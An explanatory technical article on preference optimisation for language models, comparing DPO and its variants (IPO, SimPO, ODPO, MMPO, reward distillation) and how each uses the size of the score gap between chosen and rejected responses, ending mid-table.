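# Preference optimisation that weights pairs by how clearly one response wins

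## How a model learns from pairs, and what one label leaves out

Preference optimisation is a late stage of training a language model. The model can already continue text and answer requests, and the developers want it to give the kind of answer people prefer. In this stage, the model learns from preference pairs, each made up of one prompt and two responses. An annotator labels one response "chosen" and the other "rejected". The annotator may be a person, another language model, or a program that scores text.

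Annotators often supply more than that label. Some mark their preference on a scale from "much better" through "slightly better" to a tie, and others score each response separately. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes that developers usually keep the direction of the preference and discard its size. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale and then reduced each rating to a binary signal. The makers of UltraFeedback, a popular dataset scored by an AI judge, paired the highest-rated response to each prompt with a lower-rated one picked at random. Such a procedure can pair a response scored 9 with one scored 2 for one prompt, and a 6.1 with a 6.0 for the next, but the training data doesn't record that the first gap was larger.

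### From comparisons to rewards

To learn from such labels, a method needs some assumption about how they arise. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden reward r, and that the probability of a judge preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

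The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. A reward difference of 0 gives 0.50, a difference of 1 gives 0.73, a difference of 2 gives 0.88 and a difference of 4 gives 0.98. Adding the same amount to both rewards does not change the probability.

The Bradley-Terry model has no outcome for a tie, as Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, so it gives two equally good responses an even chance of winning. It also equates the strength of a preference with how consistently judges agree. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024) object to this in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, because the model gives the probability that one response wins, not how much better it is. If two answers were identical except for a typing error in one, nearly every reader would pick the clean one, but hardly anyone would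 say it was much better. Under Bradley-Terry, the near-unanimous vote would still imply a large reward difference.

The older way to use the assumption has two steps. Developers first train a reward model, a network that gives any response a numerical score, by minimising −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) over the pairs. They then use reinforcement learning to push the language model towards high-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting from the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model. Drift is measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is how far one probability distribution lies from another, and a coefficient, beta (β), sets the strength of the penalty.

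### The DPO loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their method, DPO, starts from the fact that the penalised problem has an exact solution. If π(y) is the probability that the trained model gives to response y, and π_ref(y) is the reference model's probability for it, the best possible model satisfies

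π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here Z is a sum over every response the model could produce, and nobody can compute it in practice. Solving the equation for the reward gives r(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. But Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two rewards, and Z is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels. What remains is a reward difference that anyone can calculate from the two models' probabilities:

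u = β · [log(π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)) − log(π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected))]

This is the implicit gap. It is positive when training has raised the chosen response, relative to the reference model, by more than it has raised the rejected one. Putting u into the Bradley-Terry formula and taking the negative log-likelihood of the observed label gives the DPO loss for one pair:

loss = −log σ(u)

With β = 0.1, an implicit gap u of 1 means that the ratio of the two responses' probabilities has grown by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000. A factor this large can come from small changes at each of several hundred tokens, because the log-probability of a response is a sum over all its tokens.

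DPO spread quickly because it is simple and takes little compute. Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 3 and Nemotron 4 340B all used DPO or a variant of it. Lambert ranks DPO-like methods slightly below reinforcement learning in final quality but recommends that most practitioners start with them.

### The same coefficient for every pair at the start

Training changes the model's parameters in the direction that lowers the loss, so the gradient determines how much each pair counts. The derivation takes two steps. The derivative of σ(u) is σ(u)·σ(−u), which makes the derivative of −log σ(u) with respect to u equal to −σ(−u). The reference model is frozen, so the gradient of u is β times the gradient of the difference between the two log-probabilities. Multiplying these together and reversing the sign, since training goes downhill, gives the push that one pair exerts on the parameters:

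β · σ(−u) · [∇ log π(chosen) − ∇ log π(rejected)]

The bracketed term is the direction that raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The number in front, β·σ(−u), is the gradient coefficient.

At the first step the trained model and the reference model are the same, so both log-ratios are zero and u = 0 for every pair. Since σ(0) = 1/2, every coefficient equals β/2. With β = 0.1, the pair scored 9 against 2 and the pair scored 6.1 against 6.0 both get a coefficient of 0.05. DPO treats all pairs alike in the sense that its formula does not include the annotator's scores.

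Pairs with equal coefficients can still produce different updates, because the bracket differs from pair to pair. In *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) analyse a simplified, linear version of DPO in which each response is a list of features and δ is the chosen list minus the rejected one. Each pair then pushes the model along δ, with β·σ(−u) as the multiplier. Their example is a programming task whose correct answer is the maximum of a list. One incorrect program returns the minimum, so it gets the main idea wrong. Another returns the larger of zero and the maximum, so it has the right idea and differs from the correct program only in an unnecessary lower limit of zero. A pair that rejects either program starts with a coefficient of β/2, but the two pairs move the model in different directions.

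The same authors found evidence in an experiment that the choice of rejected response matters even when the label carries identical information. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on coding problems, keeping the prompts, the correct chosen programs and the training budget fixed. Every rejected program had failed at least one unit test. They varied only whether the rejected programs came from a model of the same size or from one with about a billion parameters. As the smaller model's share of the rejected programs rose from 0% to 100%, the trained model's success rate on held-out problems went from 59.73% to 63.28%. A recorded score would not necessarily capture such differences between rejected responses, since two paraphrases of equal quality can differ at almost every token, and a single wrong digit can ruin a long calculation while leaving the text nearly the same.

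### How DPO reweights pairs as it trains

The coefficients are equal only until training begins to change the model. As u grows, σ(−u) shrinks, so a pair that the model already separates well contributes less.

| Implicit gap u | Probability the model implies for the label | Loss | Factor σ(−u) | Coefficient at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.12 | 2.13 | 0.88 | 0.088 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.050 |
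| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.012 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.002 |

Rafailov and colleagues regard this factor as essential. When they removed it, so that training simply raised one response's probability and lowered the other's, the model could degenerate. DPO therefore does weight its pairs, and in the table the largest coefficient is almost fifty times the smallest. The weight depends on how well the model fits the label so far. The annotator's strength of preference affects it only indirectly, if decisive pairs are easier or harder to fit.

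Pairs with a clear winner do seem to be easier to learn. *Less is More* (2025), a study of how to select preference data, found that training loss fell much more slowly on pairs with margins near zero than on those with larger margins. Loss and coefficient both depend only on u, so a pair whose loss stays high also keeps a high coefficient. Suppose that partway through training the 9-against-2 pair has reached u = 2 while the 6.1-against-6.0 pair has reached only 0.3. Their sigmoid factors are then 0.12 and 0.43, so the near-tie has more than three times the coefficient of the decisive pair, even though nobody chose that ratio.

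The same mechanism also gives more weight to mislabelled pairs. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) measures the agreement between model and annotator on a scale from −1 to 1, where −1 means that the model confidently ranks the responses in the opposite order to the label. The sigmoid factor is one minus the agreement, divided by two, so it approaches its maximum of 1 as the agreement approaches −1. The factor is the same whether the model is wrong, in which case training on the pair helps most, or the label is wrong, in which case it does most harm.

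### One label per pair

It would be natural to blame the loss function for ignoring strength, but the same loss recovers strength perfectly well from richer data. Suppose 100 people compare the same two responses, and a share p of them prefer A. Averaged over their votes, the loss is

−p · log σ(u) − (1 − p) · log σ(−u)

and its slope with respect to u is σ(u) − p. The slope is zero where σ(u) = p, that is, where u = log(p/(1 − p)). A vote of 98 to 2 therefore puts the best implicit gap at log 49, or 3.89, and a vote of 52 to 48 puts it at 0.08. The dissenting votes do the work here, since each one pulls u back down and the pull grows as u rises. For an exact tie the best gap is zero, which means, as Chen and colleagues observe, that an ideal model would keep the reference model's ratio between the two responses just as it was.

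When each pair gets a single vote, p = 1 for whichever response won, and the slope becomes σ(u) − 1, which is negative for every finite u. The loss therefore keeps falling as the model widens the gap between the two responses, however wide it already is. A pair that would have split 98 to 2 and a pair that would have split 52 to 48 now have the same target, an infinite gap. The close pair also has a 48% chance of a label that points the other way, in which case the target is an infinite gap in the wrong direction.

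*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives a small example of this. Three options have true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. Judges compare options 1 and 2 a thousand times, but options 1 and 3 only once. The thousand comparisons give a close estimate of the difference in reward between options 1 and 2. Option 1 wins the single comparison with option 3 with probability 0.73 and loses it with probability 0.27, and either way the fitted difference is infinite. So about a quarter of the time, a learner that relies on the fitted rewards ranks option 3 best, though its true reward is zero. In an ordinary preference dataset, nearly every pair is compared only once, like options 1 and 3.

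The problem can arise even when most people prefer the same response. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) considers a pair that 80% of people would decide one way, for which the right reward gap is 1.39. With three annotators, there is a 51% chance that all three choose the majority's response, and the labels then look the same as if everyone agreed. The best-fitting model gives the losing response a probability of zero at any setting of β, so the penalty meant to keep the model near its reference stops working. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) likewise argues that unanimous labels imply an infinite reward difference, and that DPO produces an overconfident model by trying to match it.

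It is less clear how much of this happens in a real training run. Developers stop after a limited number of steps, long before any gap gets near infinity. A network also shares its parameters across prompts, so if a dataset holds many similar near-ties with labels pointing both ways, their effects partly cancel and the dataset behaves a little like a vote. Statistical theory partly supports this, because the fitted rewards converge on the true ones when every item is compared often enough. Zhu and colleagues attribute the failure to rarely compared items, which have too few labels to average. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues add that the older two-step method is partly protected by accident. Its reward model never fits the labels completely, so its scores stay finite and the penalty remains effective, whereas DPO has no separate reward model to underfit. So although the loss pushes gaps to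 grow without limit, this may be a poor guide to where a short run ends up.

The objection to single labels still holds despite these qualifications. *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (2024) criticises DPO and related methods for treating labels as deterministic even when annotators' judgements visibly varied. Some developers avoid the problem by removing unclear pairs. The Llama 3 team, quoted by Chen and colleagues, trained with DPO on pairs whose chosen response was "better" or "significantly better" and discarded pairs of similar responses. This is already a crude weighting scheme that gives clear pairs a weight of one and the others a weight of zero.

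### Three quantities called "margin"

Anyone who reads further in this literature will meet the word "margin" constantly, and it stands for three different things.

The recorded gap is how much better the chosen response is according to someone or something other than the model being trained. *Towards Self-Improvement of Diffusion Models via Group Preference Optimization* (2025), a paper on image generators, calls it the "pair margin" and computes it as the difference between two reward-model scores. The implicit gap, u, comes from the trained model's own probabilities. The offset is an amount the method's designer subtracts from the implicit gap inside the loss, so the model must separate the pair further to reach the same loss. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) uses "margin" for an offset in the reward-model loss and "implicit margin" for u.

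| Term | Source of the number | Changes during training? | Other names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded gap | Annotators, an AI judge or a reward model | No, unless someone rescores the data | "Pair margin"; "explicit reward margin" in *Margin Adaptive DPO*; "external" margin in *Less is More* |
| Implicit gap, u | The trained model and the reference model | Yes, at every step | "DPO margin" in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*; "reward margin" in Chen and colleagues |
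| Offset | The designer, often as a function of the recorded gap | Depends on the method | "Margin" in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* and in Lambert |

The confusion matters because the quantities do not always rise and fall together. *Less is More* compared recorded gaps from a publicly available reward model with implicit gaps from a small language model that had received brief DPO training on 2,000 pairs. Across four datasets the two barely correlated, although implicit gaps from different language models agreed well with one another. The effect of a rule such as "give less weight to large-margin pairs" therefore depends on which gap "margin" means. If it means the recorded gap, the rule plays down pairs that a judge found easy to decide. If it means the implicit gap, the rule plays down pairs that the model has already learned, which DPO does anyway.

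### Five positions

Researchers take roughly five positions on whether and how to restore the missing information about how clearly one response wins. Amini and colleagues turn the recorded gap into a training target, so that the model has to separate a decisive pair by more than a near-tie. Others give decisive pairs more weight, or train only on them. *Towards Self-Improvement of Diffusion Models via Group Preference Optimization* gives the reason that small differences in score may fall within the noise of human annotation. A third group, which includes *Margin Adaptive DPO*, gives more weight to close pairs because their signal is subtle, and less to decisive ones because a model soon overfits them. A fourth, which includes *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, weights each pair by the probability that its label identifies the better response, which need not follow the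 size of the gap. Others doubt that weighting matters much, since *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) found that higher-quality chosen responses improved the trained model regardless of the quality of the rejected ones.

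## Using the size of the gap as a training target

The best argument for putting preference strength into the loss comes from the DPO derivation, in which an ideally trained model's implicit reward gap between two responses equals the true difference in their rewards. An annotator who scores two responses 9 and 2 has therefore roughly measured the gap that training should recover. A hard label records only which response won and sets an infinite target for the gap, so a finite target could be an improvement even if the annotator's scores are fairly inaccurate.

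Scores and rewards have different units, though, and one point on a ten-point scale has no fixed value in u. Any method that turns scores into targets needs a conversion between the two, which developers usually have to tune.

### The same target for every pair

Developers who have no scores can still replace the infinite target with a finite one. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues did this with identity preference optimisation (IPO). Its loss for one pair is

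(h − 1/(2τ))²

Here h is the implicit gap before multiplication by β, and τ sets the strength of the KL penalty, as β does in DPO. The constant comes from treating preference as a regression problem, in which h should be 1/τ if the first response wins and 0 if it loses. Each labelled pair is used twice, once in each order, so one copy pulls h towards 1/τ and the other towards 0. The sum of the two squared errors is smallest halfway between, at 1/(2τ). Multiplying by τ gives every pair the same target, u = 0.5, however clear or close the preference was.

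Suppose there are only two possible responses, the reference model gives each a probability of 50%, and judges always prefer the first. DPO drives the first response's probability to 100% however strong the penalty is. Under IPO it settles at σ(1/(2τ)), which is 51% for τ = 10, 62% for τ = 1 and 99% for τ = 0.1, so a stronger penalty again keeps the model closer to the reference.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on toy problems with three or four possible responses, and it has done less well on language models. In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) compared preference methods on two versions each of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. They measured the length-controlled win rate, which is the share of comparisons an AI judge decides in a model's favour, adjusted for the judge's bias towards long answers. IPO scored below DPO in all four cases, although the researchers had tuned both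 methods. On the base version of Mistral, for instance, IPO scored 11.8% and DPO scored 15.1%.

A constant target can also leave a pair in the wrong order. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that h measures movement away from the reference model, so the final order also depends on that model's log-probabilities for the two responses. With τ = 0.1, the target is 5. If the reference model's log-probability is 20 lower for the chosen response than for the rejected one, a model that fits IPO's target perfectly still gives the chosen response a log-probability 15 lower. To rank every pair correctly, the constant would have to exceed the largest such deficit in the dataset. Some of these deficits are due to length rather than quality, since a longer response nearly always has a lower total probability.

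Meng and colleagues removed both the reference model and the effect of length. In their method, simple preference optimisation (SimPO), the loss is

−log σ( β · [average log π per token of chosen − average log π per token of rejected] − γ )

where γ is a fixed offset, the same for every pair. They recommend a β between 2.0 and 2.5 and a γ between 0.5 and 1.5. With β = 2 and γ = 1, the chosen response has to lead by 0.5 per token before the expression in the outer brackets reaches zero. That means its tokens are, on a geometric average, about 1.65 times as probable as those of the rejected response.

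To isolate the effect of the offset, the same researchers then set γ to zero and changed nothing else. The length-controlled win rate fell from 21.5% to 16.8% on the base version of Mistral, but only from 32.1% to 30.9% on the instruction-tuned version. Removing the length averaging instead lowered the win rates much further, to 11.9% and 19.1%. Both of SimPO's changes therefore helped, but the offset helped less, and its benefit depended heavily on the starting model.

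As Meng and colleagues raised the offset γ, the model ranked more held-out pairs correctly, but its win rate rose at first and then fell. Large offsets also lowered the average log-probability of the chosen responses. A model can evidently get better at telling good responses from bad ones while getting worse at writing good ones, which is a risk for any method that treats separation as the goal.

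*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) makes a related criticism of SimPO. Its derivation shows that the loss keeps pushing hard on a pair the model already ranks correctly until the chosen response leads by the full offset, whether or not that response is factually grounded. The push continues even after that, because the sigmoid factor is still 0.50 when the lead equals the offset and fades only gradually as the lead grows. An offset inside a logistic loss is thus a looser target than IPO's constant, because IPO's squared error pulls the model back if it overshoots. The derivation does not show how many more false statements the offset causes in practice.

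### Offsets that grow with the recorded gap

A fixed offset makes no distinction between a response that is slightly clumsy and one that is toxic. Amini and colleagues let the offset vary in their method, DPO with an offset (ODPO). The loss for one pair is

−log σ(u − m), with m = α · f(score of chosen − score of rejected)

where f is any increasing function and α is a constant. Setting α to zero gives back ordinary DPO.

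The ODPO paper motivates the formula with a model of noisy judgement. Suppose a judge perceives each response's reward with some random error, and the errors follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right. The difference between two independent Gumbel errors of the same scale follows the logistic distribution. The probability that the chosen response comes out ahead is then σ(u), which is the Bradley-Terry model, and the probability that it comes out ahead by more than m is σ(u − m). DPO maximises the first probability and ODPO the second. The recorded gap therefore acts as a minimum, and the loss does not penalise a model for going far beyond it.

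An offset also changes how much each pair counts. Repeating the earlier derivation with u − m in place of u gives a gradient coefficient of β·σ(m − u). At the first step, when u = 0, the sigmoid factor is 0.50 for an offset of 0, 0.73 for an offset of 1 and 0.95 for an offset of 3. A decisive pair with an offset of 3 therefore starts with almost twice the coefficient of a near-tie with no offset, as if developers had multiplied its loss by a pair weight. A positive offset can at most double the starting coefficient, because the sigmoid factor cannot exceed 1, but its relative effect grows as u rises. At u = 3, a pair with an offset of 3 has a factor of 0.50, while a pair with no offset has 0.05.

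### Llama 2's reward model

Meta's developers tried the idea in 2023, before ODPO existed, when they trained the reward models for Llama 2. Their annotators rated each preference as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better", or "negligibly better / unsure". The developers subtracted an offset from the reward difference in the usual loss. In the small version, the offsets for the four ratings were 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and in the large version they were 3, 2, 1 and 0. They then measured how often the helpfulness reward model agreed with annotators on held-out pairs:

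| Rating of the pair | No offset | Small offset | Large offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 79.1% | 80.4% | 80.7% |
| Better | 66.9% | 67.3% | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 59.8% | 60.4% | 60.5% |
| Negligibly better / unsure | 54.5% | 55.0% | 54.3% |
| Average | 62.5% | 63.0% | 62.9% |

The large offset added 1.6 points on the most decisive pairs but lost 0.2 on near-ties, where it scored 0.7 points below the small offset. One likely reason is that the large offset gives near-ties a smaller share of the early training signal. Under it, the four kinds of pair start with sigmoid factors of 0.95, 0.88, 0.73 and 0.50, from the most decisive pairs to near-ties. On average, neither offset gained more than half a point.

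The offset made the reward model's scores more extreme. They split into a high cluster and a low cluster, and the larger offset made the split more pronounced. Meta's developers noted that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such a change in the distribution of rewards. They also found that annotators rated more pairs as near-ties as Llama 2 improved, which left fewer decisive pairs for the offset to act on. Meta dropped the offset when it trained Llama 3.

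### ODPO's three tests

Amini and colleagues applied offsets directly to the language model. In their first experiment, they trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews, using a sentiment classifier to score the responses. They trained with 14 settings of beta and sampled twice from each model, recording the sentiment of the output and the KL divergence from the starting model. They then looked at the Pareto frontier, the set of results that no other result beats on both measures. ODPO produced 100% of the frontier results with 5,000 pairs, 66% with 7,500 and 100% with 10,000.

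They also compared three methods at β = 0.5. The third was SLiC-HF, an older method that uses a fixed gap of 1 for all pairs. Each cell gives the average sentiment score, then the KL divergence:

| Preference pairs | SLiC-HF | DPO | ODPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.71 at 0.55 | 0.72 at 0.39 | 0.76 at 0.35 |
| 7,500 | 0.81 at 3.56 | 0.83 at 4.13 | 0.87 at 3.09 |
| 10,000 | 0.85 at 209.42 | 0.86 at 32.32 | 0.89 at 18.73 |

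ODPO had the best score and the smallest drift at every size. Its lead over DPO in sentiment was 0.04, 0.04 and 0.03, which gives little support to the paper's claim that offsets help most when data is scarce.

The toxicity experiment supports that claim better. The researchers trained GPT-Neo, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, on prompts likely to draw toxic replies. With 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, DPO barely reduced toxicity, whereas ODPO cut it almost by half and accounted for the whole frontier. With 10,000 pairs, DPO reduced toxicity nearly as much as ODPO, whose share of the frontier fell to 57%.

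Both experiments are limited as tests of the general idea because the classifier that supplied the recorded gaps was also used as the true reward. This made the gaps correct by construction, whereas gaps taken from human ratings may be wrong.

The third experiment, on summaries of Reddit posts, used gaps from human ratings, as annotators had scored each summary on a seven-point scale. The researchers did not vary the amount of data in this experiment. GPT-4 compared the ODPO and DPO summaries of 100 test posts at five sampling temperatures, which control how random the output is. ODPO won 51%, 50%, 62%, 48% and 57% of the comparisons. With 100 posts, the standard error is about five percentage points, so only the 62% is clearly different from an even split. ODPO's summaries also did better than DPO's against human-written ones, and the difference was significant at two of the five temperatures.

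In all three experiments, Amini and colleagues set the offset m to the logarithm of the score gap, which is negative whenever the gap is below 1. At the start of training, the sigmoid factor for a gap g is σ(log g), or g/(1 + g). A gap of 1 gives 0.50, as in DPO, but a gap of 0.1 gives 0.09 and a gap of 0.01 gives 0.01. In the sentiment experiment, two reviews with opposite sentiments differed by between 1 and 2 points, while two with the same sentiment differed by at most 0.5. The offset therefore could not exceed log 2, or 0.69, and was negative for every pair with matching sentiments. Much of ODPO's effect in this experiment may have come from giving close pairs almost no weight, rather than from requiring a larger margin for decisive ones.

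ODPO also worked better with the logarithm of the gap than with the raw gap. In a comparison at 5,000 pairs, both versions beat DPO, but reaching a sentiment score of 0.8 took a KL divergence of about 1 with the raw gap and about 0.4 with the logarithm.

### Soft labels computed from the gap

A soft label replaces the statement "the chosen response wins" with a probability that it wins. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Margin Matching Preference Optimization*, compute that probability from the recorded gap. For a gap g and a scale factor s, the target and the loss are

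p = σ(s · g)

loss = −p · log σ(u) − (1 − p) · log σ(−u)

This is DPO's loss averaged over many votes, except that the method, known as MMPO, computes p from the scores instead of counting votes. The loss for a pair is therefore lowest at u = s · g, and training moves u back if it overshoots. This target is far from zero for a decisive pair and close to zero for a near-tie.

Kim and colleagues chose s = 1.1 for their 7-billion-parameter model and UltraFeedback's ten-point scores. With that value, the target probability p is 0.53 for the pair scored 6.1 against 6.0, and 0.9995 for the pair scored 9 against 2. At the first step, the size of the push is beta times (p − 0.5), which is 0.03 beta for the near-tie and 0.50 beta for the decisive pair. Soft labels therefore weight pairs even more unevenly at the start than a positive offset does, but they do so by weakening the near-ties and leaving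 decisive pairs almost unchanged.

Kim and colleagues trained models from the Gemma and Llama 3 families on two datasets. In UltraFeedback the scores came from GPT-4, and in the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) they came from the votes of Reddit users. The main measure was MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that GPT-4 grades from 1 to 10:

| Model and data | Before preference training | DPO | MMPO |
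|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, UltraFeedback | 4.73 | 6.09 | 6.10 |
| Gemma 2B, SHP | 4.73 | 5.13 | 5.57 |
| Gemma 7B, UltraFeedback | 6.84 | 7.40 | 7.53 |
| Gemma 7B, SHP | 6.84 | 6.49 | 7.23 |
| Llama 3 8B, UltraFeedback | – | 7.41 | 7.58 |

The gains on UltraFeedback are small and may be unreliable. Kim and colleagues used MT-Bench both to choose which checkpoint to report and to evaluate it. Meng and colleagues warn that MT-Bench separates methods poorly and that minor differences on it may be random. In the same experiments, when Kim and colleagues removed only the 6% of UltraFeedback pairs whose two scores were equal, DPO's result dropped from 7.40 to 6.93. That drop is more than three times as large as MMPO's advantage, which suggests how large the noise could be.

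The SHP results are more convincing. DPO made the 7-billion-parameter model worse than it was before preference training, while MMPO improved it. In a quarter of the original dataset, the two responses differ by at most two net votes, yet DPO treats the higher-scoring one as the certain winner. Kim and colleagues give the example of two answers with scores of 142 and 140. The DPO model gave the first a 96% probability of being better, and the MMPO model gave it 69%.

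The improvement seems to depend on softening the labels of the right pairs. Conservative DPO, an earlier variant, lowers the target probability by the same amount for every pair, and it scored 7.12 at both settings the researchers tried, below ordinary DPO. MMPO also did better on RewardBench, which tests how often a model prefers the better of two responses. The 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 73.0 to 75.6, and its predicted probabilities matched the actual outcomes more closely on a subset of the benchmark.

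The same loss works for training a reward model. Kim and colleagues had reward models pick the best of n responses to each MT-Bench question. The quality of the picks peaked at n = 64 with the ordinary loss but was still rising at n = 256 with soft labels. A larger n gives a flawed reward model more chances to pick a response that scores well only because of the model's errors, so this is some evidence that soft labels produce fewer such errors.

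Anthropic had trained on soft labels from an AI judge in its 2022 Constitutional AI work. The judge, a language model, chose the less harmful of two responses, and the researchers used the probabilities it gave to each option as targets for a preference model. When the judge reasoned step by step first, its probabilities were close to 0% or 100%, so the researchers limited them to between 40% and 60%. These labels reflected the judge's confidence in its choice, whereas MMPO's labels reflect the difference between two quality scores. A judge can give a high probability to a response that is only slightly better, so the two kinds of soft label can differ.

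### Regression on reward differences

If the implicit gap should equal the difference in reward, the most direct method is to train it to match. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, do this in three steps. They train a reward model on the labelled pairs, use it to score every response in the training data once, and then train the language model with the loss

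(u − [r̂(chosen) − r̂(rejected)])²

where r̂ is the reward model's score. "Distillation" means training one model to reproduce the outputs of another. The last step does not need preference labels at all, because the reward model can score any two responses to a prompt. The researchers prove that, with a sufficiently diverse set of responses, minimising this loss is equivalent to the older procedure of reinforcement learning against the same reward model. It needs no sampling of new responses during training, so it remains nearly as simple as DPO.

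The main result is that distillation did significantly better than DPO and IPO when the preference data was biased, especially in a more cautious version that uses several reward models. When the data was unbiased, the three methods performed about equally well.

*Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) places such methods in a common framework. It trains the implicit gap to match a scaled difference in reward, and the distance between the two can be measured in different ways. Squared error gives distillation, or IPO if the target is a constant. The KL divergence between the win probabilities that the two gaps imply gives the soft-label loss, apart from a term that does not affect training. As the target grows towards infinity, that loss becomes ordinary DPO.

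The unification is the paper's main theoretical result, and it also covers SimPO and a form of reinforcement learning called REINFORCE leave-one-out. Two methods often differ in several ways at once, such as the distance, the target, the number of responses per prompt and the source of the reward. Researchers can learn little from comparing them about how useful the recorded gap is unless they hold the other choices fixed, which is why Sun and colleagues ran separate ablations on these choices.

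The choice of distance has a large effect on how much each pair counts. The next table gives the size of the push at u = 0, before multiplication by beta, for the two pairs from UltraFeedback:

| Loss | 6.1 against 6.0 | 9 against 2 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Offset equal to the gap | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| Offset equal to the logarithm of the gap | 0.09 | 0.88 |
| Soft label with s = 1.1 | 0.03 | 0.50 |
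| Squared error with the gap as target | 0.20 | 14.00 |

Under squared error the push grows in proportion to the gap and has no ceiling. The logistic losses limit it to 1 or less.

### When the recorded gap is wrong

The main objection to all these methods is that an error in the recorded gap becomes an error in the target. Suppose two responses deserve a 6 and a 5, but the judge favours long answers and scores them 9 and 4. The label doesn't change, so DPO is unaffected. But distillation now trains the model towards a gap of 5 instead of 1, so the model learns the judge's full bias towards length. Soft labels reduce the damage but don't remove it. With s = 1.1, the target probability still rises from 0.75 to 0.996. Fisch and colleagues acknowledge that distillation requires a reliable reward model, which developers have to train on the same noisy preferences that caused the problem.

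One reply is that hard labels also imply the wrong gap size. A label without a gap is in effect a target of infinity, so if the true gap is 1, a mistaken target of 5 is still closer. This argument is weaker for short training runs, which end long before the gaps get that large. In those runs, a misleading score can do more harm than no score.

Developers can also adjust the conversion to the quality of the scores. Kim and colleagues tuned the scale factor on validation data and, for the 7-billion-parameter model, chose 1.1 for GPT-4's scores and 0.3 for Reddit votes. A gap of 2 then means a 90% chance of winning in the first dataset and a 65% chance in the second. Their explanation is that small gaps in GPT-4's scores reflect real differences in quality, while small gaps in votes may not. But a single scale factor corrects only for a dataset's average reliability and cannot fix a label that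 marks the worse response as the winner. Because the gap is positive by definition, the target probability never falls below 0.5, so a large gap in favour of the worse response still trains the model to prefer it.

Fisch and colleagues answer the objection by using a family of plausible reward models instead of a single one. All are reasonably consistent with the annotated preferences, and the language model is trained to maximise its worst-case improvement across the family. If one reward model puts the gap at 5 and another puts it at 0.5, the language model cannot gain much by treating it as 5. They show that in practice this amounts to adding another KL penalty to the distillation loss. The protection depends on the family containing at least one reward model close to the truth. If all of them learned to favour long answers from the same annotators, the worst case would include that bias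 too.

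## Giving decisive pairs more weight

Developers can weight pairs by the recorded score gap without converting scores into implicit reward gaps, as they would have to if the gap were a training target. They only have to decide that a pair scored 9 and 2 should change the model more than a pair scored 6.1 and 6.0.

One reason to give decisive pairs more weight is that their labels are less noisy. Suppose 98% of judges would pick the better response in the decisive pair, and 52% in the near-tie. At the start of training, a correct label pushes u up with a factor of 0.50, and a wrong label pushes it down equally hard. Averaged over the possible labels, the upward push is 0.48 for the decisive pair and 0.02 for the near-tie. Almost all of the near-tie's effect on the model is therefore noise, even though it moves the model as much as the decisive pair does.

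Decisive pairs also matter more to the user. If the model moves one percentage point of probability from the response scored 2 to the one scored 9, its expected score rises by 0.07. The same move from the response scored 6.0 to the one scored 6.1 adds 0.001. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) reaches the same conclusion formally, finding that at the start of training, a pair's value for improving the model is its gap in utility.

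Without weights, near-ties can influence training more than pairs with a clear winner. *Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2026) gives an example in which a model assigns a 50% chance to the right order in a pair with a large gap in solution quality, and 8% in a pair with a negligible gap. The sigmoid factors are 0.50 and 0.92, so the model is pushed nearly twice as hard to correct the near-tie. To counter this, the paper multiplies each pair's loss by a function of the gap. *APO2CS* (2026), also on combinatorial problems, uses weights that rise roughly in proportion to the gap when the gap is small. Combinatorial problems suit weighting because a program can compute how good a solution is, whereas language model developers have to rely on a judge.

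### Multiplying the loss

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, tested the idea on reward models. Their scaled Bradley-Terry loss is

−m · log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

where m is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". A pair with m = 3 counts as if it appeared three times in the data.

Three to five people rated each pair, and they could not choose a tie. The researchers averaged the three most similar ratings, then dropped the 10% of tasks with the widest disagreement and the 22% whose average rounded to zero. This left 6,766 training pairs, with the least certain ones already gone. They trained Llama 3.1 70B Instruct on the same pairs with three losses, and repeated the comparison from a model they had first trained to predict helpfulness scores. The results are percentages on RewardBench:

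| Starting model | Regular loss | Offset of m | Loss multiplied by m |
|---|---|---|---|
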